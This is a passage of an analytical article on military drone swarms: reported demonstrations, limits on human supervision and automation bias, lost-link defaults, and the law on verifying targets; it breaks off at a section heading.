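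From then on the drones flew themselves. Each followed its own patch of the image and would have kept following it if the tank had moved. They covered 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another. One drone caught fire, but the tank survived because the drones carried chalk instead of explosives.

In this demonstration, a person chose the target and even the places to hit. The reporter does not say who decided which drone took which point, but with five identical drones and one tank it hardly matters. She also does not describe the drones communicating after the person pressed the button, though a drone locked onto its own patch of an image may not need to. The demonstration is good evidence that one person can send five guided weapons at one object, but it does little to show that drones can divide targets among themselves.

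The other demonstration, at a military range in Florida in January 2026, came closer to that. Three drones carrying live explosives attacked three inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop dates the test to 8 January, while Auterion (2026) datelined its announcement 13 January. The Pentagon's narrator and Auterion disagreed about whether the lead drone or the operator had picked the targets. According to Auterion, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force, and the software handled navigation, formation flying, the final approach and keeping the drones out of one another's way.

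"Assigned objectives" could mean that the operator gave each drone a target. iHLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together* reports that the operator selected targets on a screen and the drones then shared their positions, status and target allocations, which gives the software a larger role. If one drone fails, another can take over its target. None of these accounts mentions a drone failing in Florida, so the test does not show how well this works.

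iHLS describes two safety features that conflict. A commander can disarm the whole swarm instantly, and if communications fail completely, each drone continues to its target. But a commander who has lost contact can't disarm anything. Anyone assessing the system should ask which of the two applies under jamming.

Auterion claims to be the first company to show "a true one-to-many lethal strike" in a live-fire setting with small, expendable drones. The claim is narrow, because if it weren't limited to companies and small drones, the Golden Horde bombs could arguably have been first, in 2021.

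The Straits Times suggests that Nemyx may already be in use in Ukraine. According to the later Bloomberg article, Auterion's drones there operate autonomously but one at a time. Lorenz Meier, the company's chief executive, says they have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes, hundreds of them using software that recognises targets. He says a human commander always checks a target the software has found before allowing a strike, but that the technology could already work without this check. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Bloomberg he was unable to comment.

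### When software picks the target

In January 2026 a single drone on a range in Sweden searched for targets, ranked what it found, chose an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The drone was part of ALMA, a programme of the manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. People had set the limits of the mission, one of them pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

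Software chose the specific target, but there was no swarm. In the tank demonstration, by contrast, a person chose the target and several drones attacked it.

Accounts differ on whether the drone was cut off. Tom's Hardware reports that it needed no communication to complete the mission, while Amir reports that the connection stayed up throughout. Both can be true. If the connection did stay up, a pilot could have stopped the attack. BAE left the strike out of its release about the event.

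Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes an arctic strike demonstration which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. Scaleout writes that the drone shares its detections with "other drones in the swarm", but it tested the complete system on one aircraft. Near the end, the company calls drones that divide search areas and hand over targets "the logical next step". A hurried reader could easily think the swarm already exists.

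None of these accounts mentions civilian vehicles on the range, but a Pentagon trial in June 2026 showed why tests should include them. The trial was part of Swarm Forge, a programme that tests drones from many companies with military operators. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions to demonstrate their systems or observe. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. A defence official told Bloomberg that some proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. He thought the software had fallen back on its training, in which it learned to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert.

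The commanders refused the targets. The official did not name the companies or say how many proposals were wrong, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. But the drones misidentified the pickups and also proposed targets outside the boundary, even though software can check whether a target is inside it with a map and a position. The boundary failed to prevent those proposals, though some other safeguard might still have blocked an attack there.

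The official said that a drone may detect and attack a target autonomously but that a commander confirms the choice, and described the humans as "on" the loop rather than "in" it. Many people would call this "in the loop" if the drone has to wait for that confirmation. Knowing whether the drones would have hit the pickups if the commander had done nothing is more informative than the label.

### Swarms for reconnaissance

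The British trial with eight drones, which Dstl reported in September 2026, concerned reconnaissance, and Dstl does not mention any strike. The laboratory tested two designs, one from BlueBear, which Saab owns, and one from a group of companies led by Applied Intuition. The Army now operates the resulting test bed and plans further trials into 2027. Dstl calls the control "collective" but does not explain how the drones divide an area, what information they exchange or what happens when one drops out.

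A surveillance swarm can still influence an attack. *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research institute FFI, quotes a developer who imagines asking a swarm to "find all enemy targets in that area". An operator then acts on the results. The developer says the operator decides what should happen and the software determines how. But the software must judge which objects are enemy targets, so it in effect chooses the targets unless the operator checks each one.

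Swarms described as "sharing information" may also be doing so through servers rather than directly between drones. The British Army reports that British, American and Australian swarms shared data instantly in a 2026 experiment. It explains that a British swarm sent its information to a British server, which passed it to the American and Australian servers. This is useful to the allies, but it is not evidence that drones from different countries divided tasks among themselves.

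### What is known about Chinese swarms

On 25 March 2026 Chinese state television showed a system called Atlas. According to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), one vehicle can launch 48 drones, one every three seconds, and a single operator can control up to 96. In a test, the system identified the command vehicle among three targets that looked alike and attacked it.

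According to the broadcast, software plays a large part in choosing the specific target, but one correct choice among three vehicles is little evidence of skill, because a random guess would be right a third of the time. If all three vehicles were targets, picking the most valuable one also doesn't show whether the software would avoid hitting a civilian vehicle such as a bus. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts linked to the state.

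An earlier broadcast, in January, claimed that one soldier could control more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* quotes a researcher at the National University of Defence Technology, who attributed the swarm's abilities to "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". This sounds like an auction or something close to one, but the researcher did not explain what the drones negotiate about, and the footage could not show it.

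The most informative account comes from CETC, the state-owned company whose logo appears on the launch vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, summarises an article by CETC's research institute. CETC claims that China has "fully mastered" the coordination of large groups of fixed-wing drones, including dynamic task allocation, and that swarms of identical drones can recover from losses and jamming. It concedes that groups of different vehicles remain difficult, that detecting small targets against a cluttered background needs work, and that adapting tactics to an opponent is still at the exploratory stage.

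CETC has an interest in praising its own products, so its admissions deserve more trust than its claims about their strengths. It complains of duplicated projects and too much hype, and warns that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. This criticism may also serve the company, because CETC also calls for unified standards, which a large state supplier would be well placed to shape.

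The operator in the Atlas footage can control 96 drones but may still need permission to attack. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the Chinese military's newspaper consider drone warfare too fast for the country's chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves.

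### Tests in October and November 2026

On 12 November the US Army launched 18 attack drones from an uncrewed ground vehicle at Grafenwöhr in Germany, after another drone had laid smoke near the practice target. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) uses "drone swarms" in its headline and "coordinated drone strikes" in its summary. The Army called the attack autonomous but did not disclose how the operator and the software shared the work, what data the drones exchanged or whether they could divide targets. A Ukrainian report, *Американський наземний робот запустив рій із 18 дронів-камікадзе* (24tv.ua), more cautiously concludes that this was a group attack by autonomous drones and not a confirmed test of a fully independent swarm. That is the right conclusion from what the Army has released, although later details could change it.

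Two weeks earlier, on 26 October, semi-autonomous US combat aircraft flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against distant aircraft. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, identifies the software as Hivemind, from the company Shield AI. According to 

In the report *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, the company did not say how many aircraft took part or which models they were. To fly in formation, each aircraft must know where the others are, but they don't need to agree on which targets each will attack.

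Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales has begun flight trials of a similar product, SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under one operator.

### Do most so-called swarms coordinate at all?

*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls autonomously coordinating swarms a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine, but RUSI sees no swarming there on a meaningful scale and quotes a Ukrainian specialist who called the combat swarm "the holy grail". Much of the disagreement is about scale. A unit that has flown more than 100 Swarmer missions with three drones each has real experience of swarming, but those missions are a small part of the fighting. Drones cause 70 to 80% of casualties in the war, and Auterion alone counts 6,000 autonomous strikes by drones that flew singly.

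RUSI's preferred description, one operator with many platforms, fits the tank demonstration and probably Pasika. It fits Swarmer less well because, although Swarmer also has one operator, its two bombers divide the work between them. A reader therefore can't tell from the number of operators whether drones coordinate, and has to find out what information the drones exchange.

Although sceptical, the RUSI paper urges Britain to place some bets on the technology. It argues that waiting for fully autonomous swarms makes armies overlook what one operator can already do with many drones. Some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mostly because radio networks are hard to extend to larger groups.

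Even people who speak of "true" swarms define them differently. In Dstl's announcement, a British brigadier defines them as groups of robots "commanded as collaborative groups", which describes how people give the orders. Yurii Humenchuk, head of the Ukrainian company Trident Group, told 24tv.ua's military section that drones in a full swarm coordinate their own actions. The five drones that hit the tank would meet the brigadier's definition, since one person commanded them together. Nobody has published enough detail to tell whether they also coordinated their own actions, as Humenchuk's definition requires.

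A convincing demonstration would remove a drone partway through an attack, show another taking over its target, and include message records proving that no operator stepped in. The published accounts of the trials above don't describe one. Until armies or companies release such evidence, the safest conclusion is that a few systems coordinate in small groups and several more may. For many others, the public cannot tell.

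In the table, "unclear" marks a point that these accounts leave open.

| System or event | Who chose the specific target | Who paired units with targets | Who released the weapon | What the units exchanged | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone salvo | Unclear | A fixed order of priority | The crew, by firing | Unclear | Press |
| V2U | Unclear | An order marked by wing colour | Unclear | Sight of the drone ahead | Press |
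| Perdix, 2016 | No targets | No targets | No strike | Unclear | Research institutes |
| Golden Horde, 2020–21 | Bombs under preset rules; a ground station for one target | Bombs, using preset plays | Aircrew, by dropping the bombs | Data by radio, details unclear | US Air Force |
| Gaza, 2021 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Press |
| Swarmer, three drones | Operator | Software | Operator | Data by radio, details unclear | A Ukrainian officer, through the press |
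| Pasika | Operator | Unclear | Operator | Radio messages, content unclear | The company and a soldier, through the press |
| Auterion, Florida | Operator, according to the company | Probably software | Operator | Position, status and target allocation | The company |
| Auterion, tank | Operator | Unclear | Operator | Unclear | A reporter who was present |
| Swarm Forge, June 2026 | Drones proposed, commanders decided | Unclear | Commanders could refuse | Unclear | An unnamed Pentagon official |
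| ALMA flight | Software | Only one drone | Software, after a person started the mission | Only one drone | The software company and the press |
| British trial | No strike reported | Unclear who divided the search | No strike reported | Unclear | Government laboratory |
| Grafenwöhr, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | US Army |
| Atlas | Software, reportedly | Software, reportedly | Unclear | Unclear | Chinese state media |

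## Supervising a swarm once it is moving

After an army launches four munitions against vehicles A, B and C, a supervisor may still have up to four ways to influence the attack, depending on the system. If approval is required, a munition attacks only after the supervisor gives it. A veto stops an attack that would otherwise go ahead. Redirection sends a munition to a different target or area, and recall ends the attack for one munition or the whole swarm.

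| Power | Link | Time | Information | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Without it, no attack starts | Enough to examine the target before it moves | What the object is and who is near it | The munition does not attack |
| Veto | Without it, nobody can stop the attack | Enough for the "no" to arrive before impact | What the object is and who is near it | The attack goes ahead |
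| Redirect | Must reach the unit, and usually the others too | Enough for the swarm to divide the work again | The old target, the new one and what the other units are doing | The unit keeps its task |
| Recall | Must reach every unit that is to turn back | Enough for the units to turn away | Only that something is wrong | The attack goes ahead |

Recall requires the least knowledge, because a supervisor who suspects a mistake can call back all four munitions without working out which one is heading for the wrong object. But this also abandons the attacks on the real targets, so a supervisor under pressure to succeed may hesitate.

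Communication delays reduce the time a supervisor has to stop an attack. Suppose the picture from munition 2 takes ten seconds to reach the supervisor, who needs five seconds to notice a bus beside A and react, and the command takes another ten seconds to get back. If the bus stops there less than 25 seconds before impact, a veto or recall will arrive too late. Even a system that asks for approval needs a way to stop an attack afterwards, because the bus may arrive after the supervisor has given approval.

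### Twenty-four proposals a minute

If twelve units search a busy area and each proposes a target every 30 seconds, the supervisor receives 24 proposals a minute and has 2.5 seconds for each. That is enough time to press a button, but probably not to examine an image, look for people nearby and consider whether a vehicle might be an ambulance.

If a proper review takes 15 seconds, one person can review four proposals a minute, which is the output of two units. In a system that requires approval, the other 20 proposals each minute wait, and after five minutes the queue has grown to 100, many of them for vehicles that have since moved. In a system with a veto, those 20 go ahead unreviewed. The two systems may have almost the same screen, and both manufacturers can say that a human supervises every attack.

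Reviewing all 24 proposals properly would take six people. Software may let one person fly twelve drones, which frees up pilots, but the army may need some of them as reviewers. It could instead limit the swarm to four proposals a minute and accept that some units will have to wait.

Another solution is to approve proposals in batches. Every 30 seconds, the supervisor sees twelve proposed targets on a map and accepts or rejects them together. That leaves 2.5 seconds per target, so batching saves time only if the supervisor stops examining each one. The supervisor then judges whether the general pattern looks right, for example whether the targets are in the expected area and not too numerous. If each proposal has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 46% of batches will contain at least one mistake. Being able to remove single targets helps only if the supervisor can tell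 which ones are wrong.

Designers can also have the software refer only doubtful cases to the supervisor. If it flags one proposal in ten, the supervisor has 25 seconds for each, which is enough time to make a real judgement. But a rule decides the other nine, and whoever wrote that rule has more influence on the attack than the supervisor. The rule also approves the software's confident mistakes, such as the tractor that scored 0.95, so the supervisor never sees them.

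### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known evidence on how much one person can supervise comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. OFFSET tested swarms of drones and ground robots in mock towns that the US Army uses for training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

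The data come from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander in a virtual-reality headset assigned tasks such as surveying a building, and software usually picked the vehicles for each task. Sensors measured the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm used these measurements to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, were above the threshold for overload.

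That average includes many quiet periods. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander sent out 74 vehicles in 35 minutes, many of them more than once. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. At 24 proposals a minute, 102 would arrive during an overload that long.

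That longest overload occurred because the radio network was failing while the commander was trying to get commands through to simulated vehicles, not because of the swarm's size. Both commanders also found it tiring to pick individual vehicles by hand when they could not rely on the software to do it. A supervisor may therefore have the least attention to spare when the system is malfunctioning and most needs supervision.

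Later in the same shift, the commander launched a mission at 13:31 in strong wind, and drones of one type began falling out of the sky almost immediately. The display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander could not start recalling the drones until 13:37, after restoring the data. On another occasion the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and the other commander later said that "we were flying blind".

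The study was also limited to two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The figure of 100 robots also needs qualifying. On the day of the visit, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, but at least 12 were simulated because only 91 real ones were available.

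The trials' most important limit for targeting is that they used printed tags to represent enemies, civilians and bombs. A drone that read a tag correctly could look up what it represented, so nobody had to judge whether a blurred shape was a radar vehicle or a lorry. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might raise the commander's workload. A supervisor might use live video to check a target, but in earlier outdoor exercises it was of little use because the images were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. The trials are good evidence that one person can direct the work of a very large swarm, but they did not test whether that person can verify its targets.

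The commander also had help from people who watched for accidents, changed batteries and passed on instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work into five roles. That team's swarm commander did not command the swarm directly. An operator gave the swarm its tasks, and an engineer monitored the network and the condition of the vehicles.

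*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) provides some older evidence on checking what robots find. It describes a team that entered a DARPA contest to explore tunnels and at first planned for very little human involvement. During the first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location, so the team gave the supervisor a larger role. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew.

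### Awareness in larger fleets

More recent experiments measure what supervisors lose track of. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced pilots supervised groups of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| Drones | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected by the fleet |
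|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | about 480 |

The last column, derived from the one before it, shows why an army might miss the problem. The fleet's output kept rising while the pilots became less aware of its condition, so a commander who counted only completed tasks would keep adding drones.

With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to improve the inspection, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alerts, though nobody had told them to work that way. One pilot considered five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and their results varied widely, but the large drop in awareness came between five and ten drones, far fewer than the hundred in OFFSET. The two studies measured different things, and a supervisor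 with a bearable workload may still not know what the drones are doing.

A swarm's size can also change during an attack, as units crash or reinforcements arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect operators, in two online studies with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, during which one drone vanished, and then named its colour. The task tended to feel harder after a small reduction in the number of drones than when the number had stayed the same. Increases of eight or more drones made answers less accurate. Real software could report a missing drone automatically, so the task is only a rough measure of how well people keep track. Several participants described relief when the number fell, but some of the strain remained. A supervisor whose swarm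 has just dropped from twelve units to ten may likewise feel relieved but still be strained from watching twelve.

### When to leave the swarm alone

A supervisor who notices something odd may make it worse by intervening immediately, because units need time to settle after a command and a new one can interrupt them. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence".

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, gave 21 people a simulated swarm of 40 robots and asked them to find 40 targets. The operator sent the robots a direction, which each robot received with some error and gradually corrected by matching its neighbours. In one condition, commands took ten seconds to reach the swarm, and information about the swarm took ten seconds to come back.

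Participants found an average of 19.9 targets without the delay and 16.7 with it. A display that predicted where the robots would be raised the average under delay to 18.9. The delay also helped the swarm stay more closely connected, because people had to wait to see what a command had done and so gave about 18 commands instead of 28. Frequent commands gave them more control over the swarm's direction but left it more scattered.

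Choosing when to intervene is difficult. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that waiting can help in one class of mathematical models and gave a method for calculating the best time to intervene. They suggested that software should help the operator, since people have a limited ability to estimate that time. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that a display can help by showing how close the robots are to agreement.

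Experience also seems to affect when operators intervene. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices supervising a simulated robot waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot standing still. Experienced people gave the robot time to recover but also stepped in when it was merely inefficient. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.

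Waiting makes sense if munition 2 keeps changing course while the four munitions are still exchanging bids, because redirecting it by hand could restart the negotiation. But if a bus has stopped beside A, waiting uses up the time left for a recall. A supervisor has to tell these situations apart, and a symbol turning back and forth on a map doesn't show whether anyone is in danger.

### Trusting the software too much

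Even a supervisor with enough time may rely too heavily on an automated system and accept bad advice (automation bias), or reject its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion). Either error can be deadly. An example of the second is the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

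Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a target in an imagined military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may explain this, although the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets were answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, without the danger or fatigue of an operation, so the result is weak evidence of how someone would behave after approving strikes all night.

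*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined whether people can tell good AI advice from bad when it comes with an explanation. Wrong advice misled participants with AI experience in 32.3% of cases and those without in 40.2%. Written explanations worked best for the experienced participants, who then switched to the AI's answer in 51.1% of cases when it was right and they were wrong, but also in 36.9% when the AI was wrong. A swarm supervisor who did no better would let many mistakes through.

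Such figures may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. Part of the bias may therefore come from participants who have no reason to make an effort. Military supervisors have a strong reason to make an effort, but they still have only 2.5 seconds.

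More accurate software does not necessarily prevent these errors. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of them when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 24 proposals arrive each minute and 99 in 100 are correct, a supervisor who approves everything will make a mistake only about once every four minutes, and between mistakes their decisions will look the same as a careful supervisor's.

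How the screen presents a proposal also matters. In an older experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), people generally changed their answers more often when the advice came from an algorithm described as highly reliable. A score of 0.95 beside the picture of a tractor may therefore discourage the supervisor from looking closely at the picture.

### What a group display hides

Designers can reduce the workload by showing the swarm as a group. A map might show one coloured area for each subgroup, with its task, progress and number of units still working, instead of 40 moving symbols. The OFFSET display grouped vehicles that shared a task and filtered out less relevant objects. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares a good display to a cash machine, whose customers don't need to know how the bank transfers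 the money.

Two pilots in the study by Xu and colleagues similarly suggested grouping the drones, for instance by the building they were inspecting, and controlling each group together. Hunt and colleagues note that summaries such as heat maps can reduce workload, but that operators often still need access to single units, for example to find a fault.

A summary of a group of proposed targets can hide a doubtful one. Suppose the recognition software gives four proposed targets scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.68. A display that shows only the average, 0.90, makes the whole group look convincing. Showing the lowest score would draw the supervisor's attention to the doubtful object. But if the software mistook a tractor for a target and scored it 0.95, the supervisor could catch the error only by seeing an image.

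Progress figures can mislead in the same way. The display would show "Three of four targets destroyed" whether all three were air-defence vehicles or one was the tractor, and the supervisor may not find out which before the next attack.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on human-swarm teams in emergencies, calls the choice of what a swarm makes visible an ethical and political question. It argues that human control is meaningful only if the person in the loop can see enough, understand how uncertain the information is and override the system. How an organisation appraises its operators also matters. If an army praises quick approvals and questions every veto, its supervisors will probably learn to approve.

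### Controlling the swarm or judging the target

UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a short brief by the United Nations disarmament institute, argues that human control must focus increasingly on the swarm as a whole to remain effective. Directing each unit would be counterproductive and most likely impossible. As the number of units grows, it becomes harder to design a workable way for people to do so. The units also respond to one another, so a command to one can change what the others do.

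This is convincing for routes, spacing and the division of work. Nobody needs to choose a flight path for each of 100 drones, and the experiments on waiting suggest that constant commands can do harm.

The objection to supervising a swarm as a whole is that each strike harms particular people and objects. A supervisor can be satisfied that a swarm of 40 munitions is searching the right valley, has lost few units and is keeping to its limits, without having judged whether one of them should strike a farmer on his tractor.

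These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a swarm can have many more units than targets. If 100 drones watch a valley with three air-defence vehicles, a supervisor can direct the drones as a group and still examine each vehicle individually. The 24 proposals a minute may also include many duplicates. If they all concern these three vehicles and the software merges them correctly, the supervisor has 20 seconds a minute for each vehicle.

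When many different targets appear at once, as in a massed assault, the army has to add reviewers, slow the attack or let the swarm strike objects that nobody has examined. One person cannot steer every unit, as UNIDIR argues, but that doesn't mean the person may stop looking at the targets, whatever the law turns out to require.

### If the supervisor loses contact

All four powers depend on a link that hills, faults or jamming can break. When it breaks, the four munitions may still exchange messages with one another, but they receive none from the supervisor. If the system requires approval, they can then carry out only attacks the supervisor has already approved, but if it relies on a veto, the attacks go ahead and the supervisor cannot stop them.

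When a munition loses contact, it follows a default instruction, usually to continue with its last order, hold position and wait, or return. Someone chose that default before launch, even if only by keeping the manufacturer's setting.

| Default | Advantage | Main risks | What a jammer achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The attack can succeed despite jamming | Nobody can respond to a bus, a surrender or a mistaken target | Prevents a recall but not the attack |
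| Hold | The supervisor may get another look if the link comes back | The munition uses up fuel, and defenders may shoot it down over people's homes | Delays the attack and may exhaust the munitions |
| Return | No attack takes place without supervision | An armed munition flies back towards friendly troops, perhaps over villages | Protects the target for as long as the jamming lasts |

Suppose the link fails when munition 2 is 60 seconds from A. If the munition continues, the supervisor's last look at A will be at least a minute old on impact. A bus at 50 km/h covers more than 800 metres in that time. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on the place, because the scene may hardly change in a minute on an empty plain but can change completely beside a bus stop.

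Holding only postpones the choice, so the default needs a second instruction for when the munition runs out of fuel. An instruction to return is also incomplete for munitions that cannot land. For these, "return" may mean flying to a place that someone has chosen as safe and crashing there. People may have fled there from the fighting by then.

Civilian systems also use these options. The simulated drones in the *FleetScape* study carry on, hold position or fly home when something serious goes wrong, such as the loss of GPS. For an inspection drone, stopping is usually the cautious choice and causes little more than a delay. If an army under attack stops its drones, the air-defence unit they were sent to destroy may survive and shoot down a helicopter. The army therefore has a reason to prefer "continue", the default that iHLS reports for Auterion's drones.

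*GURU* (2026) describes how DARPA's CODE programme had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Completing a mission in such a trial shows that the aircraft can work without the commander, but not that the commander would have wanted them to carry on if something had changed on the ground.

The default for lost contact can change during the attack. An army could make a munition turn back if it loses contact before a person has approved its specific target, but let it continue after that approval unless contact stays lost for more than 20 seconds. This limits how old the human judgement can be when the munition strikes. It also gives the defender a chance to save vehicle A by jamming the link for 21 seconds, so a commander who badly needs the vehicle destroyed will be tempted to allow a longer period.

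## Judging lawfulness: who selected the target

After munition 2 strikes vehicle A, a legal adviser will want to know who checked that A was a lawful target, and when. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it does not mention software that finds a target after launch. An officer who named A could have checked it beforehand, but one who ordered an attack on any air-defence vehicles in the valley may never have seen A, and lawyers disagree about how that officer can meet the duty to verify.

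In September 2026, states meeting in Geneva also tried to define which weapons select their own targets. This is a separate question, because a swarm can fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon and still attack something that nobody verified.

### The four parts of verification

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Aurel Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify into four parts. Attackers must gather information about the possible target, assess how reliable that information is, characterise the target in law, and individuate it, which means confirming that the object they are about to strike is the one they judged lawful.

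Suppose an officer wants to attack an air-defence vehicle. The officer collects drone images and an intercepted radio message, and an analyst checks how old the images are and whether the message could be a trick. The officer then concludes that the vehicle is a military objective. The last step is to make sure that the vehicle in the munition's path is the one in the images, not a lorry that has since parked in its place.

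Even if rocket launchers are military objectives, the object in front of a sensor may be something else, such as the ice-cream van in Sari's example. His shorter article, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), cites several authorities for the view that the law requires checking what the specific object is. Norway's military manual says a planned attack must locate "the right person", and the American manual calls for confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the appeal judges asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object attacked. These authorities are good evidence that verification concerns a particular object, but they do not settle whether software may carry it out.

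NATO doctrine divides the work of selecting a target into several stages. Staff locate and describe possible targets, test the intelligence and decide whether each target is lawful. Immediately before the attack, operators must still identify the object as the approved target. A swarm that searches for any air-defence vehicle performs this final check itself, but it can only compare what its sensors detect with a target profile, because no specific object has been approved.

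Swarms add a difficulty because one unit can find a target and another can strike it. Suppose munition 1 correctly recognises A at the crossroads and sends its position to munition 2, which arrives 40 seconds later. By then A, travelling at 50 km/h, could be more than 500 metres away, and a lorry could be in its place. If munition 2 attacks whatever is at that position, no person or munition has singled out the lorry, even though munition 1 made no mistake and the auction worked. An investigator should therefore ask whether the munition that struck had itself recognised the object or relied on another unit's report.

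### Harpy and SPICE-250

Two Israeli weapons already in service show how people and machines can share the four parts. Sari's first example is Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. Harpy compares the signals it receives with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, dives when it finds a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

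Before launch, people decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, compile the library and set the confidence required for a match. The weapon then gathers the information, assesses the match and singles out the radar it attacks.

In one mode, SPICE-250 learns the features of a type of target before the strike and compares them with what its camera-like seeker detects. Users also set a policy on whether it may attack secondary targets. The division of labour is the same as with Harpy, but Sari considers the machine's share larger. The weapon relies on visible features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and it must track the object from detection to strike.

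The hostile radar signal that Harpy detects is better evidence for distinction than a vehicle's shape, because the signal comes from the activity that makes the object a target, while an air-defence vehicle may have the same shape as a lorry carrying a crane. The signal is no better for judging proportionality, since it doesn't show whether a bus is parked next to the radar.

Armed forces have mostly used such weapons where mistakes are less likely. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists missiles, radars and warships as typical targets. Most of these weapons operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. A swarm that has lost contact with its operators and is searching a valley with 200 civilian vehicles meets neither condition.

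### The ICRC's case for judging before launch

The ICRC argues that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine. Users of an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, accounting for changes they can reasonably foresee.

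Under this rule, the officer who sends the swarm into the valley must be satisfied about anything there that might match the profile. The earlier example assumed that the software wrongly accepts 1% of civilian vehicles. If there are 200 in the valley and the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 87%. On a plain with only two civilian vehicles, it would be about 2%. The officer could not reasonably approve the valley search in advance, but the search of the plain might be acceptable if people could also rule out excessive harm to anyone near a real target.

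The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation. It would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present and a person can intervene in time. It would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and any that target people.

### Sari's reply

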